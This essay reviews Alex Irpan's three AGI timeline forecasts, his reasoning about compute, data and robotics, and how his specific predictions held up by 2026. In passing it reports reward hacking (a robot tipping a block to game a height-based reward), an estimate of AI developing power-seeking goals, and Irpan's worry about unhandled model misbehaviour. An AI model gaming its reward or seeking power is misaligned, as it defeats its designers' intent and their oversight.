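# Alex Irpan's AI forecasts: how he makes them and how they have held up

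## Irpan's definition of AGI and his three sets of dates

Alex Irpan is a machine learning researcher at Google who has made three forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, though researchers disagree on exactly where to draw the line. Irpan made his first forecast in 2015 and revised it in August 2020 and January 2024. He explained both revisions at length on his blog, Sorta Insightful.

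For most of that period he worked on robot learning, which means teaching robots skills from data instead of hand-written instructions. He became known outside robotics through a 2018 essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and Irpan argued that it was much less dependable than its headline results suggested. In 2024, after eight years on the robotics team, he moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

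Irpan states his views on AGI as percentile forecasts, which name the year by which AGI has a given chance of existing. For example, "10% by 2035" means a one in ten chance that AGI exists by that year. The year with a 50% chance is the median. The range from the 10% year to the 90% year covers the middle 80% of the probability, and a wider range means the forecaster is less certain. These forecasts give probabilities for only a few years, so readers have to estimate the probabilities for the years in between.

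### What counts as AGI

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) defined AGI as an AI system that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". He preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most and leaves open how the system is built. He used the same definition in 2024.

The definition is harder to meet than it may look because it includes physical jobs such as nursing, plumbing and warehouse work. A program that could do every desk job would still fall short if physical work made up more than 5% of all economically valuable work. When he changed jobs, Irpan wrote that software-only agents will start working before general-purpose robots do. If he is right, physical work is likely to be among the last kinds of work an AI learns to do before it meets his definition.

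In his 2024 forecast, Irpan clarified that AI would meet the 95% threshold by doing either the entire job of 95% of workers or 95% of every worker's job. In the second case, AGI by his definition could arrive without mass unemployment. Nearly everyone might still be employed, with each person's job built around the small part that AI could not do.

In an online discussion of the 2020 post, one commenter doubted that anyone could measure the 95% threshold. Two hundred years ago most work was farming. Machines now do more than 95% of what those farmers did, yet nobody spends 95% of national income on farming, because people moved into other jobs. The commenter expected people to respond to AI in the same way, by continuing to shift to whatever they did comparatively well. The commenter suggested that the threshold could mean 95% of GDP going to compute (the calculation used to train and run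 AI models), 95% unemployment, or computers doing 95% of the jobs that exist today. The last reading stops working once jobs have changed so much that neither a person nor a computer is clearly doing the old one. Spending on compute equal to twenty times all wages would be a clear criterion, but plentiful compute would be cheap, so the condition might never be met, even with AI far beyond human ability.

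This objection weakens the 2024 clarification more than the original wording, because the clarification concerns work that AI actually does, while the original concerns what AI is able to do. A judge could test ability before the economy changes, by listing the jobs people hold at a given date and asking whether the system could do them as well as people do. But the result would depend on the date chosen. Farm machinery would come close to passing with a list from the 1820s, while a list that was always kept current would keep shifting towards whatever machines do badly. Two careful judges could easily disagree by several years about when Irpan's AGI arrived, so his dates are no more precise than that.

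Irpan also thinks AI could begin to matter before AGI. In 2024 he agreed with the core of an argument from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that a lab with the resources to train an AI also has the resources to run an enormous number of copies of it. Those copies could outdo people through scale and ease of use before any one of them was as capable as a person. Irpan thought Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies was too high. On this view, large effects could come years before the dates his percentiles give for AGI.

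### The three forecasts

| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% (median) | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Years from 10% to 90% | 25 | 35 | 42 |

The 2015 figures are known only from Irpan's 2020 post, which lists them beside their replacements. They are therefore slightly weaker evidence than the later sets, which he published when he made them.

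All three sets leave a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2070 or never. Only the earlier dates changed. In 2020 Irpan moved the 10% year ten years earlier and the median five years earlier. He warned readers not to expect an argument for the exact size of these shifts, which he attributed to "a gut feeling", but he did give reasons for their direction, chiefly better research tools, progress in learning from unlabelled data and a larger role for compute.

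Irpan's 2020 revision moved his median date for AGI by only five years, from 2050 to 2045, but it raised his chance of AGI by 2045 from 10% to 50%. The increase was this large because his 2015 forecast had put 40% of its probability between 2045 and 2050. He moved his 10% date by ten years, from 2045 to 2035, but this changed the probability of AGI by 2035 much less. If the 10% chance in the 2015 forecast is spread evenly over the years before 2045, that forecast already gave about a 7% chance by 2035, which the 2020 forecast raised to 10%.

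The 2024 revision shows the opposite pattern. The median stayed at 2045, but the 10% year moved seven years earlier, and the chance of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 25%. The real change was somewhat larger than those figures show, because more than three years had passed without AGI. Under the 2020 forecast, that alone should have lowered the chance of AGI by 2035 to about 7%.

In *Eight Years Later*, published in August 2023, Irpan put the odds that he would write about timelines again within a year at 90%, but said he was not planning a big update to them.

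Because the median stayed the same, the probability added before 2035 had to come from the decade that followed. The 2020 forecast placed 40% of its probability between 2035 and 2045, and the 2024 forecast places 25% there. If 2035 arrives without AGI, the 2020 forecast implies a 44% chance of AGI in the next ten years, while the 2024 forecast implies 33%, even though it is the more bullish of the two. This is coherent if one thinks, as Irpan did by 2024, that AGI comes fairly soon if ever larger models keep improving and takes a good while if they stop. Reaching 2035 without AGI would be evidence that they had stopped improving.

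The interval between the 10% and 90% years also grew each time. In 2020, Irpan widened it deliberately because he judged that the field had surprised him more often than it should have, in both directions. In 2024, it grew because he moved the 10% year earlier and left the 90% year unchanged.

### The yearly chance behind each forecast

The shape of a forecast is easier to judge as a yearly chance: given that AGI has not arrived so far, how likely is it to arrive in the next twelve months? Let *P(a)* be the chance of AGI by year *a* and *P(b)* the chance by a later year *b*. If the yearly chance *r* is constant between the two, then

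(1 − *r*)^(*b* − *a*) = (1 − *P(b)*) / (1 − *P(a)*).

In the 2020 forecast, the chance that AGI has still not arrived falls from 90% in 2035 to 50% in 2045, a ratio of 0.556. The tenth root of 0.556 is 0.943, so *r* is about 5.7%. The same calculation for every interval gives the following.

| Forecast | Period | Yearly chance of AGI, if none so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2045 | 0.35% |
| | 2045–2050 | 11.1% |
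| | 2050–2070 | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 2020–2035 | 0.7% |
| | 2035–2045 | 5.7% |
| | 2045–2070 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 2024–2028 | 2.6% |
| | 2028–2035 | 2.6% |
| | 2035–2045 | 4.0% |
| | 2045–2070 | 6.2% |

The decimals in these figures are not reliable, because the years used to calculate them are approximate. For instance, Irpan described "by 2028" as roughly five years away, and counting five years instead of four lowers the first 2024 figure from 2.6% to 2.1%. But some of the jumps between periods are far too large to be explained by rounding.

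The 2015 forecast is the strangest of the three, because the yearly chance of AGI it implies is very low for thirty years, rises about thirtyfold in 2045, and falls again after 2050. It is hard to think of a belief about technology that would produce this pattern. Irpan noticed part of the problem in 2020. He had allowed five years for the cumulative chance to climb from 10% to 50% and twenty for it to climb from 50% to 90%, a split he called "absurdly skewed". His new figures allowed ten years and twenty-five.

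That removed the sharp drop in probability after the median but left a steep rise before it. Several people in the online discussion objected to this. One found it odd to give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next fifteen years and another 40% in the ten years after that, because this seemed to express a rather firm view of how the next two decades will go. The commenter had seen that Irpan had already addressed the skew, but thought he had not gone far enough and that the chance within fifteen years should be substantially higher. Another reader said the problem was much more obvious once you plotted the numbers.

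In yearly terms, the complaint is that the chance of AGI rises eightfold around 2035. Irpan's percentiles don't strictly imply a sudden step, but they leave little room for the gradual rise he may have had in mind. If the yearly chance never falls over time, it can't exceed about 6.2% before 2045, because that is its average afterwards. To average 5.7% from 2035 to 2045, it must then be close to 6% for most of that decade, whereas before 2035 it averages 0.7%. A smoother climb is possible only if the yearly chance peaks in the 2040s and then declines, which brings back a version of the 2015 oddity. Irpan could have defended the jump with a specific reason to expect some missing ingredient to turn up in the mid-2030s, but he gave none, and his appeal to gut feeling suggests that he didn't have one.

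The 2024 forecast mostly resolves the objection. Its yearly chance of AGI starts at about 2.6%, rises to 4% after 2035 and reaches 6.2% after 2045, as one would expect from somebody who thinks AGI is possible now and becomes more likely as the field matures. It also moves the chance of AGI by 2035 to 25%, in the direction the commenter had urged more than three years earlier.

### Statements since January 2024

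The January 2024 percentiles are Irpan's latest known set. He has written about AI several times since then, and his remarks are relevant to the forecast but don't replace it.

When Irpan explained his move to safety research in 2024, he described his timelines as faster than the general public's and slower than those of people working directly on the most advanced language models. People had told him that "10% chance in 5 years" was crazy, some because they found it far too high and others far too low. The phrase matches his January figure, so he does not seem to have changed his forecast when he changed jobs. He also expected superhuman AI within his lifetime. He thought the chance that the current approach would get all the way there was low, but higher than he was comfortable with.

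In the same post, Irpan puts the chance that AI "will wreck everything" at about 2%. He reached this estimate by asking how likely transformative AI is by a certain date, how likely such a system is to develop goals, how likely those goals are to involve seeking power, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Because the estimate depends on all four answers, readers cannot derive a timeline from it.

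Irpan wrote less about AGI timelines in his later posts. His August 2025 post for the blog's tenth anniversary gave no new dates. In March 2026 he signed, in a personal capacity, a court filing by Google and OpenAI employees supporting the AI company Anthropic in its lawsuit against the US Department of War. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) wrote that he does not want fully autonomous weapons to exist, and that AI is not reliable enough for them anyway. The one exception he could think of was shooting down a missile already in flight, when a human would react too late. His judgement about reliability concerns the AI of early 2026 in a field where mistakes kill people, and it is compatible with either a short or a long timeline to AGI.

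By August 2026 Irpan sounded more worried. He wrote that AI kept doing "increasingly concerning things, without obvious signs of slowing down", and that misbehaviour by models did not feel handled (Irpan, 2026). He had probably not come to expect a long plateau, but he didn't attach a year to the remark.

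## How he reasons from compute, tools and robotics to a date

Irpan chose his dates by gut feeling rather than calculation, so his arguments can support moving a date earlier or later but don't establish whether to move it by five years or ten. In 2020 he told readers to decide for themselves how much to adjust after hearing why his thinking had changed.

Other forecasters have calculated a year for AGI by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and extending the past growth of computer hardware until it reaches that amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1998 to forecast that computers costing about $1,000 would match animals somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and rival humans in the 2020s. The essayist Gwern judged in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that such forecasts were holding up. Irpan dislikes them. He wrote that they oversimplify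 the discussion, but chose not to go into his reasons.

To predict a year for AGI from the growth of computing power, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how much computing power AGI requires. Comparison with the brain gives a crude estimate, but Irpan rejected that method and did not replace it. His arguments therefore indicate only whether his forecast should move earlier or later, and he relies on gut feeling to choose the date.

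### Compute and ideas

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. He raised compute's share to 65% in 2020 and to about 80% in 2024. He called the split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas let researchers use hardware better and more hardware lets them try more ideas.

The 2015 figure reflected his belief that models lacked several things a general intelligence would need, and that more compute would not supply them. By 2020, many successes had come from making models larger. His main example was GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI, although he had revised his dates before people began experimenting with it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. It had learned only to predict the next piece of a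 text, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks. Irpan saw no good reason to be confident that a model a hundred times larger would not be qualitatively different again. He also suspected that people overrate their own intelligence, which would mean models have less far to go than it seems.

His timeline gets shorter when he attributes more of AI progress to compute, because he expects hardware to improve faster than the supply of ideas grows. The supply of ideas depends on the number of machine learning researchers, and he thought worldwide consumer demand for faster hardware was a much stronger force.

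One of his reasons for going to 80% shows how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. In 2020 he had guessed that giving a next-word predictor anything like intent would be very difficult. Researchers then found that they could get most of the way by training a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. A model of 1.5 billion parameters tuned this way outperformed an untuned one of 175 billion. Irpan concluded that people needed fewer ideas to exploit scale than he had thought. But instruction tuning was itself an idea, and it improved the model at least as much as making it a hundred times larger, so another forecaster could count the same result in favour of algorithms.

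Irpan (2024) took up a new use of compute in December 2024, when he discussed OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. This moves some of the computation from training to answering. He cited experiments by Andy Jones on the board game Hex, in which fifteen times more compute during play made up for ten times less in training. That can be a good trade because a single answer uses far less compute than training. Irpan compared it to a choice between spending another million dollars on training and another cent on each answer. He suspected that the rate would be several orders of magnitude worse for messier problems, but thought the idea well worth checking.

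His comparison leaves out how often people use the model. At a cent each, a hundred million answers cost the same million dollars, and a popular product can reach that number quickly. Extra thinking time is therefore most attractive for rare and valuable questions, such as research problems, where Irpan also said more intelligence is useful. He gave no new dates, though this argument is a reason to expect scaling to last longer.

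### Tools and data

Irpan decided in 2020 that his earlier forecast had also neglected improvements in research tools. He counts software libraries, debugging skills, data management and whole neighbouring fields as tools. Computer vision is a tool to a roboticist, because better vision makes better robots. He argued that most such gains multiply. Ten separate improvements of 1.26 times give roughly a tenfold improvement (1.26^10 ≈ 10.1), and ten experts with different skills may find those much easier to achieve than a single tenfold breakthrough.

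This works if each gain applies to the whole output, but not if it speeds up only one part of the job. Irpan's own rule of thumb was that coding twice as fast gives perhaps 1.5 times as much research. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of a researcher's time, doubling its speed multiplies output by 1 / (1 − *f*/2), which equals 1.5 when *f* is two thirds. Even instant coding would then only triple the output, because the other third of the work would take as long as before. Better tools are a good reason to expect an earlier date, but the tenfold example overstates their effect.

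He had also expected a shortage of labelled data to hold the field back. Most of deep learning's successes around 2015 came from supervised learning, in which people label each example, such as by marking a photograph as a cat. It is easy to define a model ten times larger, but getting ten times as many labels takes roughly ten times as much human work. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because somebody has to check that the model is earning its reward in the intended way.

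Researchers disagreed about how much more data a larger model needs. Irpan took exponents from two papers and concluded that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that model size should grow as a power of dataset size, so their exponents have to be inverted to give the data requirement. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) gave dataset size as a power of model size. The exponents Irpan quotes give slightly different figures from his.

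| Exponent | Task | Data needed for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness, 0.573 | image classification | 10^(1/0.573) = 55.6 times |
| Hestness, 0.72 | language | 10^(1/0.72) = 24.5 times |
| Kaplan, 0.74 | language | 10^0.74 = 5.5 times |

Irpan attributed the disagreement to how the two teams trained their models. As he read the papers, Kaplan's team assumed a fixed compute budget and found it more efficient to train a very large model briefly, while Hestness's team trained each model until it stopped improving.

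Rounding 55.6 down to 50 does no harm. The low end matters more, because he went on to assume a factor of 4 "to be generous". For a hundredfold increase in model size, a factor of 4 per tenfold step means 16 times the data, whereas a factor of 5.5 means 30 times. The correction strengthens his argument that even the low figure would require an impractical amount of labelling.

Unsupervised learning loosens this constraint because it needs no labels. GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. Irpan accepted that a labelled example is worth more than an unlabelled one, but a lab can collect far more unlabelled examples for the same effort. Several new methods for learning from unlabelled images had also impressed him. In 2020 he still thought unsupervised learning was definitely not good enough, though it was closer than he had expected. By 2024 he saw no further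 advance in its algorithms large enough to affect his dates, and he thought compute was driving the gains.

### What robotics taught him about difficulty

Irpan's work on robots made him doubt that AI methods transfer easily from demonstrations to practical use. He collected the evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). Researchers often test deep reinforcement learning on Atari video games. The best system he cited needed about 18 million frames to reach human level, measured by its median score across 57 games. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. DeepMind also taught simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. The training used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, or about 6,400 CPU hours on Irpan's assumption that each worker was one processor.

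The methods were also unreliable. He ran one program ten times on a very simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from. Three of the ten runs failed, and the field still counted a method with that failure rate as working.

Failure rates like this slow down research as well as training. When Irpan started at Google, he expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks. It took him six because of software bugs, even though he had relevant experience and could ask the paper's first author, who was an intern there, for help. If correct code fails 30% of the time, a failed run is weak evidence of a bug, and even two failures in a row will happen by chance 9% of the time. Researchers have to repeat each experiment many times before they can tell a mistake from bad luck. At this point Irpan doubted that hardware would fix everything,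 though he expected faster machines to make the need for huge amounts of practice less of a problem.

The essay came three years after his first forecast, so these results can't explain the 2015 dates, but they show what he was used to in the years before he revised those dates. In 2020 he decided that he had been drawing the wrong conclusion from that kind of experience. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, prompted this change. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that when researchers say AGI is decades away, they are often reporting how long it would take them with their present tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years pass between the whole field barely managing something with neural networks and one computer science graduate being able to do it in a week. The most common answer was five. Leading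 researchers won't notice this from their own work, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard.

Irpan accepted the point and thought it "deserved shaving off a few years". He wrote that research tools will always feel inadequate because researchers keep finding problems that nobody has built a tool for yet. This argument rebuts a bad reason for late dates, but it doesn't support any particular earlier date. Yudkowsky himself concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments confidently more than a year or two ahead. How quickly a task gets easier is better evidence than how hard it feels. In one example from Irpan's 2018 essay, the practice needed to reach human level on Atari fell from 70 million frames to 18 million between two papers published in 2017.

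Robotics still makes him cautious, but for a different reason. In July 2024, Irpan (2024) argued that robot learning is slow because it has to deal with the real world, where sensors are imperfect and the surroundings change without warning. He expected language models to face the same problems when people put them to use. For instance, a chatbot that searches the web may find articles about its own past mistakes and change its answers. Even in the controlled setting of the board game Go, a researcher beat a top program in more than 90% of games with a strategy learned from an adversarial AI. Irpan suspected that large general-purpose models were "overhyped short-term and underhyped long term".

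This is compatible with his self-criticism. Tools improve, but the world AI has to work in stays just as messy, so one should expect a delay between an impressive system and one that can do 95% of economically valuable work. Such a delay would help justify a median well after his 10% year, although Irpan does not make this argument.

### Trying hard to say no

In both forecasting posts, Irpan tests his doubts with an exercise he calls "trying hard to say no". He assumes that AGI is possible soon, writes down the most plausible way it could happen, and then asks how hard that story is to reject. He reasons that anyone who thinks AGI is far away ought to be able to refute the best case for the opposite view, or at least the best case they can come up with themselves.

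In Irpan's 2020 story, progress would have to come from scaling existing models, since a short timeline leaves little room for a completely new approach. Scaling is expensive, so he imagined a tool built on a model at least as large as GPT-3 and useful enough for businesses to pay for. The revenue would buy more hardware, and the company would lend its spare capacity to researchers, who would train larger models. He had already seen demand for AI lead to new hardware at Google, which realised in 2013 that its growing use of neural networks might force it to double its number of data centres, and developed its own chip in response.

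The larger models would then learn from images and sound as well as text. Researchers in different fields would converge on the few methods that kept improving with scale, and so would learn more from one another. Eventually the models would lack only the senses that require a body, such as touch and taste, and Irpan doubted that intelligence depends on those.

He judged the story unlikely because so much had to go right. New abilities had to keep emerging with scale, hardware and energy supply had to keep up, and learning from several kinds of data had to work. He thought the weakest point was that unsupervised learning might succeed with language and fail elsewhere. But a long list of conditions can make a story seem less likely than it is. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would have a 17% chance of all being met, but these conditions are not independent, because a profitable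 product makes money available for meeting all the others. The story was also only one route to AGI, so rejecting it would not have ruled out the others.

When he repeated the exercise in 2024, Irpan took the cycle of products, revenue and hardware for granted and asked what could make scaling fail. He said he didn't know enough about hardware, so he concentrated on data. Labs were already trying to train on everything on the internet, and he doubted that they could collect enough additional data by hand. He expected models to generate their own training data instead.

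The idea comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, turning compute into data. It had worked well in games but almost nowhere else. A game can run faster than real time, restart at any point, and end with a clear winner. Irpan suggested that for language models, dialogue could replace the game and a separate model could score the responses. He had some evidence that this was feasible, since one early study had found GPT-4's labels about as accurate as those of human crowdworkers. If it worked, people would only need to start the process in new areas and check the results. As a fallback, labs could use compute for search, trying many possible continuations before choosing one.

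The scoring model is the weak part of this plan. A model that scores text can be wrong, whereas in games the rules determine who has won. Irpan's 2018 essay describes many programs that exploited a faulty score. One robot that was supposed to pick up a toy block was rewarded for the height of the block's underside, and it learned to tip the block over. Irpan acknowledged that his 2024 story relied heavily on model-generated data and that the gains might diminish.

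He replied to several objections in an appendix, including that AI-written text would pollute the internet and spoil future training data. Irpan thought this would matter in the short term and that labs would find ways around it, because filtered AI text would eventually be good enough to train on. This reply mostly restates his main assumption. He was more persuasive about a related worry, that models will have seen the test questions during training, which makes progress hard to measure. Robotics researchers had managed with expensive and bad tests since 2016, so he expected this to be "annoying rather than existential".

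Another objection was that scaling is a difficult skill which might become too hard to master. The example was Meta's OPT, a large language model that fell short of expectations. Its developers published a log of their troubles, including a mysterious fault they traced to an accidental software upgrade. Irpan thought such problems were unlikely to stop progress, given how far people had already scaled computing and projects such as the Apollo programme, but he admitted that he had no specific argument against the objection.

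The objection about physical work is the most serious one for Irpan's definition of AGI, because most training data contains no physical action. He replied that intelligence probably does not depend on data about physical action, but conceded that good performance at real tasks probably does. He hoped that models could help generate the missing data, and had co-led a robotics project, AutoRT, partly to collect more of it. Given his reply, an extremely capable software system is easier to imagine than AGI as he defines it.

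### Why the median stayed at 2045

Irpan bases both forecasts on two hypotheses, which he spelled out in 2024. Either scaling is enough for AGI, or current methods will reach their limits and researchers will need very different ideas, which will take a while to find. His dates depend on how likely he thinks each one is, but he gave no figure for that in either post.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on the 2020 post asked why Irpan gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2035 if 65% of progress comes from compute. The commenter expected compute per dollar to grow 20 to 100 times by then and training budgets to grow a thousandfold, which together would give 20,000 to 100,000 times more compute. The commenter suspected that Irpan was giving too much credit to the brain's computing power, but Irpan rejects forecasts based on it. A better defence of his estimate is that 65% is a share of progress,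 not a probability, so someone can credit compute with most of the progress and still believe that a missing idea will delay AGI for decades.

The commenter still had a point. Irpan himself saw no good reason to be confident that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would disappoint. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so training such a model on 30 times the data would take about 3,000 times the compute. By the commenter's figures, the field would pass that level well before 2035. Much of the evidence on whether scaling is enough would therefore arrive in a period in which Irpan saw only a 10% chance of AGI.

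By 2024 Irpan thought the evidence increasingly favoured scaling, but he did not change his median. This needs more explanation than he gave, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a fast one in which scaling keeps working and a slow one in which it stops.

| Illustrative example | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 50% | 80% |
| Slow world | 0% | 42.5% |
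| 20% chance of the fast world | 10% | 50% |
| 50% chance of the fast world | 25% | 61% |

Giving the fast world a 20% chance produces exactly Irpan's 2020 figures for 2035 and 2045. Raising that chance to 50% gives his new figure for 2035, but it also raises the chance of AGI by 2045 to 61%, which puts the median before 2045. To bring the 2045 figure back to 50% with the fast world unchanged, the chance of AGI by 2045 in the slow world has to drop from 42.5% to 20%. One could instead lower the fast world's figure for 2045 to 57.5%, but then the chance of AGI there would barely rise between 2035 and 2045, which is hard to believe if scaling works. So Irpan's unchanged median makes most sense if he had also become more pessimistic about what happens when scaling stops.

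Irpan's 2024 post contains a possible reason to expect slower progress if scaling fails, though he didn't say he had come to expect this. Research on specialised methods for transferring skills between tasks had dried up, and it was hard to justify looking for better general reinforcement learning algorithms when the same compute could go into training larger models. If scaling fails after years of this, the field will have fewer alternatives ready. But Irpan had argued in July 2023 that a field speeds up when more people work in it, and in 2024 he expected the growing pool of people with research ideas to bring some speedup. That would help most if scaling fails, because progress would then depend on new ideas. For his median to stay at 2045, the loss of alternatives would have to slow progress enough to offset both the extra researchers and his greater confidence in scaling, and he made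 no argument that it does.

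## Which of his specific predictions came true

Besides dates for AGI, Irpan's posts contain many narrower predictions about which methods would work and which products would make money. The table grades them by what had happened by late 2026. A prediction is right if what he described happened and wrong if it did not. It is partly right if only some of it happened or if it happened in a different way, and open if it cannot be settled yet.

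| Made | Claim | Counts as right if | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2018 | RL can't solve your problem, at least 70% of the time | It would have failed on 70% of the problems people brought him | Open |
| Feb 2018 | Ask again in a few years, when maybe it can | Outsiders can use RL on their own problems | Partly right |
| Feb 2018 | RL could serve as just the fine-tuning step | Leading systems learn by other means first | Right |
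| Feb 2018 | Programs could learn their reward functions | Leading systems use rewards learned from people | Right |
| Feb 2018 | Transfer learning and metalearning are the future | Those methods let models reuse what they have learned | Partly right |
| Feb 2018 | Hardware won't fix everything | Big increases in compute leave known faults in place | Right |
| June 2018 | About 50%: OpenAI's bots beat a professional Dota 2 team in August | The bots win a match | Did not happen |
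| Aug 2020 | Adding intent or agency to a next-word predictor is much harder than it sounds | Years of work bring little success | Wrong on intent, partly right on agency |
| Aug 2020 | Coding tools could become critical to routine programming | They change how programmers ordinarily work | Right |
| Aug 2020 | Design, verification and debugging stay with humans for now | People still do most of this work a few years later | Right at first, now out of date |
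| Aug 2020 | Unsupervised learning may fail outside language | Images, sound and video lag far behind text | Wrong |
| Aug 2020 | Products pay for hardware, which allows larger models | AI revenue funds larger training runs | Right, but profit is open |
| Jan 2024 | Models will generate good training data | Leading models improve by training on model output | Partly right |
| Jan 2024 | Search ought to work with language models | Leading models gain from search when they answer | Partly right |
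| Jan 2024 | Extra compute is better spent on pretraining than on better RL | RL stays a minor part of training | Wrong |

### The 2018 claims about reinforcement learning

Nobody can check Irpan's 70% estimate because there is no list of the problems people brought to him, but the state of the field in 2018 supports it. When he looked for companies that used deep RL in real products, the best examples he could find were two Google projects, one to cut data centres' power use and one to automate the design of image-recognition models.

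Irpan had advised readers to ask again in a few years. Chen Tessler gave an early answer in 2020, arguing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised. Tessler wrote mainly about continuous control, in which a program sets quantities such as the force on a robot's joint. He considered deep RL to work once agents found good solutions consistently, instead of succeeding on some runs and failing on others by chance.

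That answers Irpan's complaint about unreliable training, but it doesn't help somebody with a new problem and no experience of tuning, as Tessler's own experiments show. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and an agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. On one simulated robot, a standard algorithm did best at γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps, and became unstable above that. Another robot needed a longer horizon. In earlier work the same algorithm had failed completely on a simulated humanoid, but Tessler made it match the best methods just by tuning it.

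Access was still a problem in 2025. A conference talk summary on the website of AI Engineer, which runs events for software developers, described it as the practical constraint because training of this kind was not yet feasible for startups and individual researchers. If someone had taken Irpan's advice and asked again seven years later, the answer would have been yes at a large lab but probably not at a small company.

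The essay ended with nine futures that Irpan found plausible. He gave none of them a probability, so he deserves only limited credit for the ones that came true. Anyone who lists nine directions for a field will probably get some right, and there is no penalty for the wrong ones.

Irpan's best prediction was that RL would be used as a fine-tuning step. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already worked this way, so he was predicting the spread of a known method. DeepMind used it again for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II and began by imitating human games (Irpan 2019, *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*). AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level but still lost some games to professionals (Irpan 2019, *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*). Chatbots then made the method standard. By 2024 Irpan had what he wanted but was "not happy about it", because people who trained chatbots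 told him that almost any RL algorithm would work if the data on human preferences was good.

Those chatbots also support his suggestion that programs could learn their rewards. People compared answers, a model learned to predict which ones they would prefer, and RL trained the chatbot to score well with that model. Irpan thought this worked largely because a penalty kept the chatbot close to a version trained only on human examples. Labs have since added another source of reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), wrote that RL from verifiable rewards became a major stage of training in 2025. In this method, the model earns its reward by passing an automatic check, for example on a maths or coding puzzle.

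Irpan called transfer learning, the reuse of knowledge from earlier tasks, "absolutely the future". He thought much the same of metalearning, in which a system learns how to learn. A warehouse robot, for instance, might learn to navigate in general and then adapt to one building. He was right about the goal, since large models trained on internet text came to attempt new tasks without extra training, but they owed little to the specialised techniques he had in mind.

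His doubt about hardware was tested within months. OpenAI had built a team of bots for Dota 2, a team-based video game, and aimed to beat professionals at a tournament in August 2018. Irpan (2018) gave the bots about a 50% chance of succeeding, because their progress showed no sign of a plateau. They lost both matches, then beat the world champions in April 2019. The loss is weak evidence about his judgement because he had given even odds, and the later win supports his reasoning.

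OpenAI beat the champions by running existing methods on thousands of processors for months. But OpenAI conceded that such methods still need so much experience that they can be impractical outside a game or simulation. Irpan's doubt that hardware would fix *everything* has held up, although such a doubt is hard to get wrong.

### The 2020 claims

Irpan's guess about intent and agency was wrong, as he concedes. He wrote in 2024 that he had not foreseen how flexible next-word prediction would be.

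His evidence was that a tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion. The small model in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) actually has 1.3 billion parameters. The paper's headline comparison uses a model trained with RL on human feedback after supervised training on examples, but Irpan drew his own line on the chart to compare the version with supervised training alone. "Outperform" here means that human raters preferred the small model's answers, not that those answers showed more knowledge. Even with these corrections, the prediction was wrong, because following instructions turned out to be fairly easy to teach.

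He could have defended himself a little better. In 2020 he guessed that it would be hard to add intent or agency by changing the model's training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Instruction tuning kept the same loss and changed only the training text. Agency also took far longer than intent. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents basically did not work before December 2025 and basically have since (quoted in Willison, 2026). December 2025 was more than five years after Irpan's post.

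Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, found the route easier to predict. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he recalled an old blog post in which he had expected developers to turn text predictors into chatbots and then train them to write notes to themselves to reach better answers. He considered each step obvious.

Irpan did better on coding tools. In 2020 he said he would not be surprised if the GPT-3 coding demos became critical to routine programming once they were five times better. This took a while, and Irpan (2022) still found OpenAI's code-writing model Codex "occasionally amazing, often frustrating", because he kept having to delete code that was almost correct but still wrong.

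The 2026 evidence is much stronger. One demo Irpan quoted in 2020 turned a description of a page layout into code. By February 2026, in the passage Willison quotes, Karpathy was describing agents that could complete large, long tasks and were extremely disruptive to the usual way of programming. This is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement of output, but it describes the kind of change Irpan had in mind.

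His guess that design, verification and debugging would stay with humans "for now" held only until the same change, because an agent can't finish a large programming task without finding and fixing many of its own mistakes. Checking may be the part that stays with humans longest. A swarm of AI agents wrote Amazon's official software for imitating its cloud services on a local computer, and Willison (2026) counted 29,684 saved changes in the first three weeks, or about 1,400 a day, far more than a small team could read carefully.

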